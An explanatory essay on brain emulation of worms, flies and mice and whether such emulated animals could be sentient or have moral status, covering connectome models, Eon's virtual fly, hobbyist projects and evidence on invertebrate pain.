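# Would an uploaded animal be conscious, and would it matter morally?

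## What is an uploaded animal, and what could give it moral status?

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, the head of Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, announced that the company had copied a fruit fly into a computer. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) describes a program that combines a wiring map of a fly's brain with a simulated body. Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" and added that nobody knows what its experience is.

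That remark leaves open whether such a program could have any experience, and whether people would then owe it anything. If a copied fly can suffer, running it carelessly is a kind of cruelty that anyone with the file can repeat as often as they like. If it can't, any concern for it could have gone to living animals instead. So far researchers have modelled whole nervous systems only for very small animals, chiefly worms and flies, but they are working towards the mouse, and few people doubt that a mouse feels pain.

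### How a brain is copied

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three parts: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model of it, ideally in a body.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. They either insert electrodes or film the brain through a microscope, using fluorescent indicators that light up when a neuron is active. They use the recordings to set the model's parameters and to check whether the finished model behaves like the original. Recording is the weakest step in the process. By late 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. The nearest attempts reached about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a roundworm one millimetre long.

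Mapping kills the animal, if it is not dead already. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, take the brain out, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. For FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain that Eon used, the first round of corrections took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

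The product is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Its mathematical form is a large table, mostly zeros, in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. A plus or minus sign can show whether the connection excites or inhibits. Researchers have about ten such maps of the roundworm and several of the fruit fly. The largest map of any brain so far covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* introduced it in September 2026. It has over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections, according to Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). By late 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports estimates that mapping the rest will take another 10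 to 15 years.

A table of synapse counts is not enough to simulate a brain, because it lacks the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, and the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers have to measure these, look them up, fit them to recordings or guess. Most start with the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simplified model cell that adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The boldest simplification is in a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 and Eon later adopted. It gives every neuron in the fly's brain the same settings, and it calculates the strength of each connection by multiplying its value in the signed table by one constant, which the team found by trial and error.

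The computer can then calculate the state of every neuron, step by step. Engineers connect the model's outputs to a virtual or robotic body and feed signals from the body's touch, vision or smell sensors back into the model's sensory neurons. If the simulated animal differs from the living one, the modellers learn that the model is missing something.

### Simulation, emulation, upload

A weather model and an emulator for an old games console both imitate something on a computer. The weather model represents the air as coarse blocks and uses approximate equations. It forecasts tomorrow fairly well and next month badly. The console emulator reproduces the logic of the original processor, memory and graphics chip, so it can run games its programmers never tried as the original machine would have.

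Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing its internal workings. An emulation matches the outputs because it carries out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation that is not an emulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

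The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" matters because nobody yet knows how detailed a copy of a brain has to be. Someone who emulates a console can ignore the electrons in its chips, because engineers designed those chips so that only the logic matters, but brains weren't designed that way. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the required level of detail as a question for experiment, and meanwhile propose a minimum standard, which they call a minimal brain emulation. It requires a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, connections that can grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several compartments instead of as single points, and interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond). Even a model that met this standard would only be a candidate, because how faithfully it matches the animal has to be measured separately. None of the models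 they reviewed scored highly on every count, and Eon's fly, which uses the simplest kind of model neuron and cannot form long-term memories, is well below the minimum.

An "emulated animal" is a running emulation of an animal's brain, with or without a virtual body. The term is more neutral than the popular word "upload", which implies that the emulation is the original animal, moved into a computer. Carboncopies, a group concerned with brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for careful definitions and agreed measures of success. Whether the emulation is the original animal mostly doesn't matter morally. If a program can be in pain, its pain matters whether it is the original fly or a new one that resembles it.

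### Feeling and mattering

A being is conscious if it has any subjective experience. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a child chases a ball across a field. The chase feels like something to the child but not to the ball. A creature can be conscious in this sense without being intelligent, and without being able to reflect on its experiences or even notice that it has them.

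Sentience is narrower than consciousness: it is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Pain is the usual example, but hunger, fear, relief and pleasure also count. A being could be conscious without being sentient. We can at least imagine a creature that sees light and smells fruit but never finds anything pleasant or unpleasant. An emulation of only an animal's visual system might be like that, if it had any experiences.

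Moral status means mattering morally in one's own right, and a being that has it is a moral patient. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, contrast moral patients with a wheelchair, which can matter a great deal, but only because of the person who uses it. A moral agent is a being that can have duties and be blamed for neglecting them. Most adults are both patients and agents, while a newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. If mice and flies have moral status, they too are patients but not agents, so the question about an emulated mouse is whether anyone can wrong it.

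### What could make an animal, or its copy, a moral patient

The most widely accepted basis for moral status is sentience. The argument is that suffering is against the interests of any being that suffers, and that we owe it to such beings to reduce their suffering where we can. Butlin and Lappas note that some philosophers call this view orthodoxy. It is attractive because it gives a simple explanation of why we can wrong a dog, but not a ball, by kicking it.

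There is more disagreement about whether consciousness without good or bad feelings would be enough for moral status. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers has defended the view that it would. The obvious objection is that if nothing can go well or badly for a being, there seems to be nothing others can do for its sake. But even someone who thinks moral status requires sentience has to care about consciousness, because it is most of what sentience consists of. Butlin and Lappas mention a proposal that an experience may feel good or bad because it carries an evaluation of something. Agents constantly evaluate their options and surroundings, so on this account many conscious agents would also be sentient.

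An older tradition bases moral status on higher mental powers. Immanuel Kant grounded dignity in autonomy, the ability to set one's own ends by reasoning, and later philosophers have proposed self-awareness, plans for the future, or the capacity to care about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* reviews these accounts and the standard objection that infants don't meet their criteria. Many of the accounts therefore concern only *full* moral status, the strong protection against being killed or experimented on that adult humans have. Unlike Kant's, they allow for a lesser status.

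*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, July 2026) takes this tradition in a new direction. It starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted someone as a person, for purposes of political justice, if they had two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Rawls wanted a definition that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could share, so he kept disputed claims about the mind out of it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, and that adding sentience to the definition would bring back the kind of dispute Rawls was trying to avoid. A machine that felt nothing could then in principle be a person with claims of its own, though they do not think any present system qualifies. They answer the complaint that this ignores what matters most, whether the machine can suffer, by saying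 that it would be a serious wrong to treat a person as *merely* a thing that suffers.

Even if the argument works for machines that reason, it gives little reason to grant moral status to an uploaded fly or mouse. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say they know of no chimpanzee that can obey Kant's moral law, and they allow that sentience may be the right way to think about duties to animals. A faithful copy of a mouse would understand justice no better than a mouse does. Less demanding versions of the idea require only fairly complex preferences and goals, with or without consciousness. If one of those is right, an emulated mouse might qualify simply because it pursues things as a mouse does, and we wouldn't need to settle what it feels. But this is a minority position, and a fly's goals may be too simple to meet even that standard.

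That leaves sentience as the main route to moral status, with bare consciousness as a disputed extension of it. Birch does not claim to know which animals are sentient, so he identifies *sentience candidates*. An animal is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people design precautions. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, such as the mouse, and adult insects, such as the fruit fly. He lists roundworms only as a priority for further investigation.

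People may also have reasons to treat an emulated animal decently that don't depend on its moral status. Within days of the release of the male fly map, hobbyists had it playing video games. One of them sent a pulse to two of its dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment signal whenever it took damage in *Doom*. Some onlookers were uneasy, and one called it torture. Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, replied that these virtual brains are not conscious. Kant would have worried instead that people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to one another. That might be a good reason not to torment a virtual fly for fun, but it concerns the effect on other people, so it gives the fly no moral status.

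### Why this is not the chatbot question

Most public argument about machine consciousness concerns chatbots, and little of it applies to uploaded animals. A chatbot learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so it can produce a moving account of pain whether or not it feels any. This is one form of what Birch calls the gaming problem. An emulated fly has not learned from human writing and does not produce such accounts. The case for its having feelings is that the living fly may have them, and the emulation copies the organisation of the living fly's nervous system.

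Birch observes that emulations of animal brains could be sentient without being at all impressive. He considers how to define a ban on research that risks creating artificial sentience, and notes that one natural definition would cover any neuron-by-neuron emulation of a sentience candidate but miss chatbots.

The contrast holds only to the extent that the system is copied from the animal. Mineault looked at how the September demonstrations worked and found that many of them put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or used machine learning to adjust the connectome itself. When such a fly plays well, it is mostly because of the training, so its performance is poor evidence of what the fly's own wiring can do.

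### Three questions

The first question is whether the original animal feels anything. If fruit flies have no experiences, a perfect copy of one presumably has none either.

People who agree about which animals feel can still disagree about whether an uploaded copy would. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does within a system, whatever the system is made of, so a good enough copy would feel what the original felt. They can still doubt whether a particular copy is good enough. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living things that a program does not have.

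The chance that an emulated animal feels is the chance that the living animal feels multiplied by the chance that a faithful copy of a feeling animal would feel too. If someone thinks it 50% likely that flies feel and 20% likely that a faithful copy would too, their estimate for an emulated fly should be 10%. If they think it 95% likely that mice feel, their estimate for an emulated mouse rises to 19%, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about the copying. These figures are invented, but they show why even excellent evidence about living mice cannot settle whether emulated mice feel.

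When we cannot tell whether a being is sentient, Birch recommends in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) that decision-makers ask whether it is a sentience candidate, a priority for investigation, or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. They can answer this question with the evidence they have, but they must still decide how much caution a 10% chance of suffering deserves and who should pay for it.

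## How close are today's simulated worms and flies to the real animals?

Those percentages apply to a faithful copy of an animal, and nobody has made one yet. A model can resemble a living animal in its wiring, neural activity or behaviour, and it may do well in one respect and badly in another. Videos mostly show behaviour, which is the easiest of the three to imitate without copying the brain, so a simulated fly that walks convincingly may reproduce very little of a real fly's brain.

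### OpenWorm and the 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to copy. It has only 302 neurons, and John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes attempts to turn that map into a working simulation. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that responded to a poke on the head and did little else. The group did not know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm respond as a real one would. The simulation therefore did not show how a real worm produces that response.

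OpenWorm, a scattered group of academics and engineers who want to simulate the whole worm in open-source software, began work in early 2011. That year David Dalrymple, who was running a parallel project at MIT, wrote in an online comment that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still unsolved in 2020. He dropped his project in 2012, and the problem is still unsolved.

Asterisk attributes the shortfall to a lack of data. White's map, like any connectome, doesn't show how strong the connections are, what electrical properties the cells have, or how these change as the worm learns. For decades, researchers could measure these only by attaching a fine electrode to a living neuron by hand, and a skilled experimenter can manage about three neurons at once. White's map was also pieced together from five worms, and the same neuron can differ in size and electrical properties from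 one worm to the next.

Worm neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread beyond the synapse, which a wiring map doesn't show. Kramer, Wan, Pugliese and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, tracked ten neurons while worms steered towards smells they liked and away from smells they disliked. The neurons became active in a regular order as the worm reversed, turned and set off again. One neuron, RIM, releases a chemical called tyramine, which lets the others switch their activity at the right moment. Removing RIM's tyramine severely disrupted both the steering and the order of activity. A model of these worms that contained only their synapses could not have predicted this.

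OpenWorm (2026) describes the current state of its software in a February roadmap. The model has all 302 neurons, but they are identical. Their electrical behaviour comes from four generic types of ion channel, which the modellers borrowed from studies of muscle. The neurons drive 95 muscles in a soft body made of about 100,000 simulated particles. A standard run covers 15 milliseconds of crawling. OpenWorm reports that the worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency come within 15% of a normal worm's, but the same roadmap lists the project's movement-checking software as broken. Signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so tapping the simulated worm has no effect on its nervous system.

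The project plans to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct types, then add a sense of touch and 31,479 chemical interactions of a kind that synapse maps leave out, and eventually simulate all 959 cells of the adult body other than eggs, sperm and their precursors. The roadmap set targets of September 2026 for the distinct neurons and December for touch, but it does not mark either stage as finished. The project has little money. In May 2026 White donated his share of a scientific prize to it, which *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* (Larson, 2026) reports was the largest single gift in its history. The gift will pay for an update to a worm anatomy viewer and for students' travel to conferences.

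An accurate simulation of the worm may still be possible. Asterisk argues that the tools have only now become available: microscopes fast enough to film a worm's whole brain, brighter fluorescent indicators, and software that can infer the properties of each cell from thousands of such films. But any laptop can handle the worm's 302 neurons, so the difficulty of simulating it counts against the popular assumption that, once a brain has been mapped, uploading it is mostly a matter of computing power.

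### A fly brain without a body

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of a fly's brain with 127,400 neurons, about 400 times as many as a worm has, and no body. The researchers switch on some of the model's sensory neurons and see which other neurons fire. The model predicted the results of many experiments on living flies.

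Each neuron *i* has a voltage *v<sub>i</sub>*, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input *g<sub>i</sub>*, which starts at zero. They change according to two equations:

d*v<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = (*g<sub>i</sub>* − (*v<sub>i</sub>* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*

d*g<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = −*g<sub>i</sub>* / *τ*

The first equation is the "leaky" part. It pulls the voltage towards its resting value plus whatever input is present, over a time *T* of 20 milliseconds. The second makes the input fade over a time *τ* of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, every neuron it connects to receives a jump in input. When neuron *j* fires, the input of neuron *i* jumps by

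*w<sub>ij</sub>* = 0.275 mV × *s<sub>j</sub>* × *A<sub>ij</sub>*

where *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the synapse count from the connectome, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is +1 if neuron *j* excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them.

Suppose neuron *j* makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron *i*. One spike from *j* adds 27.5 millivolts to the input, but the input fades before the voltage can fully respond, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. Neuron *i* fires when its voltage has risen by 7 millivolts, which two spikes can produce if they arrive almost together.

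Shiu and colleagues took all of these constants except the 0.275 from earlier work on flies. They chose 0.275 so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made one feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The signs are based on another group's software, which predicts from microscope images which chemical each synapse releases. The model treats neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin, whose real effects are slower and more complicated. Some of these choices affect the results. When the team counted glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, although they do in flies.

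A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs. So the result depends on the fly's actual wiring, not only on the network's size and density.

The model also predicted effects that were not already known. One class of taste neuron, Ir94e, responds to weak salt, and researchers had thought that it attracts flies to food. In the model it suppressed feeding, though less forcefully than bitter taste, which could stop the response even to strong sugar. The team tested this in living flies with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Switching on the Ir94e neurons did stop flies from extending the proboscis to weak sugar but not to strong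 sugar, while switching on the bitter neurons stopped both.

Grooming was a more independent test, because the team had set the constant using only the feeding circuit. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate it, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Anyone reading the map would expect both groups to activate the neuron, but in the model, three inhibitory neurons seem to prevent the group with 78 from doing so.

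The team checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Most of the predictions came from a single screen, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched for movement of the proboscis. Only 14 types produced any, so guessing "no movement" every time would have been right in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for the model. Without the screen, the model's score drops to 84%, which is still good for a model that treats all neurons as the same.

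In a living brain many neurons fire all the time, but in the model every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibition has no effect on a neuron that isn't already excited. This probably explains why the model was wrong about a cell type named Phantom, which seems to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model was also wrong about a cell type named Usnea, and the researchers found signs in living flies that Usnea works through neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model omits. The model also leaves out hunger and other internal states, the shapes of neurons, and the direct electrical connections between some of them. Shiu and colleagues do not trust its absolute firing rates and rely only on comparisons between conditions.

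Each experiment simulated one second at a time. Even the strongest sugar signal set off only 455 of the 127,400 neurons, and the rest did not fire at all. The team therefore tested a handful of routes from a sense organ to a muscle. A model can get those right without anything like the constant activity of a living fly's brain.

### Eon's fly

By March 2026 Shiu was working at Eon, which had connected this brain model to a body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post published a few days after the viral video, is much more guarded than the announcement. It describes the project as combining models that other groups had already published. One of these is the body, NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It moves in a physics simulator that calculates forces and contacts.

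The program repeats the same cycle every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. If a leg touches sugar, the program activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model, and if virtual dust has gathered on the antennae, it activates the touch neurons there. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a living fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. It converts this activity into simple commands, such as a walking speed or a turn. The body carries out the commands, which changes what it touches, and the cycle starts again. Eon Systems notes that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

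A fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon used two types for steering, one for forward speed and a few for grooming, and treated the firing of the neuron MN9 as the signal to feed. None of these neurons moves a leg. In a living fly, the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord turn such signals into coordinated steps, but the map Eon used covers only the brain. Eon replaced the nerve cord with controllers from other software, already trained to imitate how real flies walk. The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from the positions of its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

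Vision has even less effect and hardly changes what the fly does. A separate model of the fly's visual system calculates what the virtual eyes would see and passes the result to the brain model, but Eon itself calls this visual activity "decorative". The team also chose by hand how strongly each stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how far a descending neuron turns the body. The virtual fly is never hungry or full and learns nothing, whereas hunger, fullness and learning all change how a living fly responds to the same taste or touch.

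Andregg announced "91% behavior accuracy" without defining it in his thread, and the technical post has no definition either. The most likely source is Shiu's paper, because 91% of its 164 predictions held and Andregg credits the figure to the same four ingredients: the connections, their weights, their signs and the simple model neuron. If so, the number measures how well a simulated brain with no body predicted the roles of particular neurons in feeding and grooming, not how often the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Eon has published no comparison of the two.

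The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) collected outside researchers' reactions. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, wanted the behaviour measured against real data by clear standards, and noted that the simulated fly does not fly. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said he would have expected a technical report detailed enough for other scientists to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, said the team was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, because it lacked details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths. That is slightly too harsh, because the brain model does use predicted neurotransmitters, though only to set whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory. It also uses synapse counts to approximate connection strengths, which nobody has measured.

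The most damaging criticism is that a simulated body that can already walk and groom can hide the failures of the brain model that steers it. The Carboncopies Foundation argues this in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. If the body is rigid enough and its world simple enough, almost any input will produce fly-like behaviour, even random numbers. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) have since produced realistic fly walking from a worm's connectome (*The digital sphinx*). Carboncopies wants modellers to compare the activity inside the model with that of a living fly, for example in the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the insect turns. This is practical, because Shiu and colleagues mention a similar model from another group that did reproduce the compass.

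Andregg stood by the word "upload" when The Verge put these criticisms to him, though he conceded that the fly isn't a perfect replica and said uploading comes in levels. He also said he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc.", and he has promised it a rich environment. But the program's sensory neurons respond to a virtual banana much as a smoke alarm responds to smoke, and a response alone doesn't show that anything is experienced. Sight is an especially poor example because, by Eon's own account, the fly's vision has almost no effect on its behavior.

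The demonstration still has some value, because Shiu's experiments give good reason to think that when virtual sugar sets off feeding, the activity follows roughly the same route as in a real fly. The walking, which looks the most lifelike, depends least on the connectome. Jonathan Birch told The Verge that nobody should ever say "uploaded animal", since even a perfect version of what Eon is attempting would copy only the animal's brain.

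### The male fly learns to play Doom, or doesn't

Six months later, on 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published the male fly's connectome, which includes the missing nerve cord, after a decade's work. As Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* explains, the brain and nerve cord come from the same animal, so a modeller can follow a signal from an eye or antenna through the brain to the neurons that work the legs. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential game changer for simulations.

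Its first users were mostly hobbyists. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Tulsa, made the fly that plays *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. According to his post, quoted in Gizmodo (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the program maps the resulting activity to the game's controls, and the pulse that follows damage goes to two dopamine cells called PPL101 "as reinforcement". In living flies, these cells help signal punishment, for instance when a fly learns to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a New York Times story that appeared in Business Standard, instead describes dopamine as a reward for killing an enemy. Wormuth may have changed the program, or the reporter may have misunderstood it, but his own post is better evidence of how the project began.

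The simulated fly plays *Doom* badly. Wormuth told the Times that it had managed to kill an enemy, but that he didn't think it had learned that this was the way to win. This is unsurprising, because in a model like Shiu's, a dopamine cell is just another excitatory neuron and the strengths of the synapses never change. A pulse to that cell therefore has no effect once the activity dies away. For the pulse to work as a punishment, the programmer has to add a rule for how it weakens or strengthens particular synapses, because the connectome doesn't include one. An injured living fly also has much more happening inside it than a pulse in two cells.

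Other projects followed within days. Jessica Paquette used the map to play *Super Mario 64*. Mario jumped about and kept bumping into walls, and Paquette wrote that an AI model had written all the code. Mark Unthank, a developer in Italy, got a simulated fly to parallel park a car after hundreds of failed attempts, and said the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do". The maker of a fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* admitted to Mineault that the program had learned only one track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

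*FlyJack* is a simulated fly that plays blackjack, with a brain model wired according to the older female map. According to its maker, the player's total and the dealer's card enter the model as smells, each coded as a firing rate between 20 and 150 spikes a second, because visual signals failed to reach the central brain. The program then estimates whether it is better to take another card or stop by adding up the activity of the model's neurons, each multiplied by a learned number. Those numbers are the only part that the maker trained, so everything the program has learned about blackjack is in them. The synapses stay fixed, and the leg movements are scripted animations. For each decision, the program replays one of five stored simulations instead of running the brain model during play.

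Modellers could eventually use the nerve cord to replace ready-made controllers like Eon's, by connecting the map's own motor neurons to the muscles of a virtual body. But getting signals to run all the way from the senses to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem, as Mineault wrote in mid-September.

### What a mouse would take

Eon told The Verge that it wants to build a full emulation of a mouse brain within two years, which would mean by early 2028. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of what it would cost just to map them. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes, would cost another $7–21 billion.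 The whole job would take up to 17 years.

The newer estimate of about $100 million and five years relies on three inventions. Researchers can now use a polymer to swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them trace neurons with cheaper light microscopes. The research organisation E11 Bio has developed protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, so neurons are harder to confuse. And in 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that speeds up proofreading to about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. Even at that speed, proofreading a whole mouse brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres would take more than seven million hours. The $100 million figure depends on the coloured labels, or some further improvement, eliminating much of that work, and nobody has yet tried these methods on an entire mouse brain. The McGovern Institute's estimate of 10 to 15 years may be the safer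 guess. On either estimate, Eon's emulation is due well before the brain map it would need is finished.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of simulated time. But it did not copy any actual person's brain, because the team had no wiring map and extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan, which cannot show single cells. Detailed models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

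Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Even so, forecasts from inside the field are optimistic. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that a working model of a small animal's brain may be only a few years away.

The hardest part of simulating a mouse may be recording its living brain. Light penetrates only about 750 microns into tissue, according to Asterisk, so researchers can hope to film the whole brain of a worm, a fly or a larval zebrafish, but not a mouse. They would have to infer what most of a mouse's neurons do from their structure and from partial recordings, which nobody has yet managed even for a worm's 302 neurons.

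## Are the animals being copied sentient in the first place?

Of these animals, the mouse is the most likely to be sentient and the hardest to copy. The roundworm is the easiest to copy, since a laptop can simulate its neurons, but few biologists would bet that it feels anything. The fruit fly and the zebrafish lie somewhere in between, and most of the debate is about the fly.

All four animals have nociception, the ability to detect harmful heat, chemicals or pressure and react to them. Nociception is different from pain. People pull their hand off a hot stove before they feel anything, because the spinal cord triggers the withdrawal while a slower signal is still travelling to the brain. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that a reflex can't easily explain, such as lasting sensitivity after an injury, difficult kinds of learning, accepting harm to get a reward, or something like a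 mood. These markers make sentience more probable but don't prove it.

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published a short statement of how far experts agree on animal consciousness. *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* explains that the organisers worked out the text with 39 scholars, and that they chose a declaration because a review paper gives only its own authors' views. The signatories see "strong scientific support" for consciousness in mammals and birds. They are more cautious about insects. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and other animals have consciousness experts declare* (2024) quotes them as finding "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates" and in many invertebrates, "including, at minimum, cephalopod mollusks, decapod crustaceans and insects". Roundworms are not on the list. About 480 researchers had signed by the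 time *Premature declarations on animal consciousness* criticised the text as a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. The signatures record opinions, so the strength of the case still depends on the experiments.

Birch ranks the animals similarly. He counts adult zebrafish, mice and adult flies as sentience candidates, but insect larvae and roundworms only as investigation priorities. He uses the latter term for animals that don't yet qualify as candidates but plausibly could with more research, and that people already affect in ways that might call for precautions if they qualified.

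### The worm

*C. elegans* avoids harm, learns, and has a simple kind of sleep. After a five-second electric shock, it keeps fleeing for more than a minute, which some researchers have compared to fear. It also seems to weigh one need against another. A hungry worm will cross a strip of ground that would dry it out to reach the smell of food, while a well-fed worm stays where it is. The philosopher Liz Irvine argues that the worm meets many of the criteria for pain that Birch and his colleagues drew up for octopuses and crabs.

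Birch doubts that this behaviour is good evidence that worms feel, though he does not think the idea absurd. Neuroscientists know roughly how it works. Hunger dampens a threat-detecting neuron, probably through a single inhibitory connection, so a starving worm becomes less sensitive to dryness. The worm need not represent what it might gain or lose by crossing. Oressia Zalucki and her colleagues have traced another of the worm's trade-offs, between food and a repellent chemical, to just five neurons. These are arranged much like circuits that work unconsciously in mammals.

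Simple learning is also weak evidence of sentience, because a single neuron can do it, and hardly anyone thinks a lone neuron feels pleasure. Björn Brembs and his colleagues found that a neuron taken from a sea slug will fire more often if a reward signal follows its firing.

### Flies, bees and ants

For most of the twentieth century, entomologists doubted that insects felt pain. In an influential 1984 review, C. H. Eisemann and colleagues wrote that they knew of no insect that limped on an injured leg, and described a locust that went on eating while a mantis ate it. More recent experiments suggest that insects are less indifferent to injury.

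In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization* (2019), Khuong, Wang and colleagues put fruit flies on a hot plate in groups of ten. Healthy flies hardly reacted at temperatures up to 38 °C, but at 42 °C each made about three escape attempts a minute. The team then cut off the right middle leg of other flies and let them recover. For the first two days these flies behaved normally. By the fifth day they were trying to escape from the plate at 38 °C, and they were still doing so after three weeks. They walked no faster than uninjured flies, so they weren't just more active. Doctors see a similar pattern, called allodynia, in people whose damaged nerves make a harmless touch or mild warmth hurt.

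The researchers also found why the flies became oversensitive. Signals from the damaged leg had killed about 40% of the neurons in the nerve cord that release GABA, a chemical that quietens other neurons. When the team blocked this cell death, the flies did not become oversensitive. Similar cell loss contributes to nerve pain in rodents, but the team found no loss of GABA in the fly's brain. The experiment shows that injury makes a fly's nervous system more excitable through a mechanism that mammals share, but it doesn't show whether the fly feels anything.

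Ants also become more sensitive after an injury. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) removed or burned one foot of black garden ants and compared them with ants that they had only anaesthetised and handled, with 70 to 100 ants in each group. Four days later they put the ants on a slowly warming plate. The ants with a missing foot sped up at 36 °C and the unharmed ones at 38 °C. The burned ants sped up only at 40 °C, but they reacted earlier than the unharmed ants when measured by the share of time they spent moving. In a separate check of 30 burned and 30 unharmed ants, 43% of the burned ones limped soon after the injury, compared with 3% of the others. This clearly shows that insects can limp, though a limp may mean only that a foot no longer works properly.

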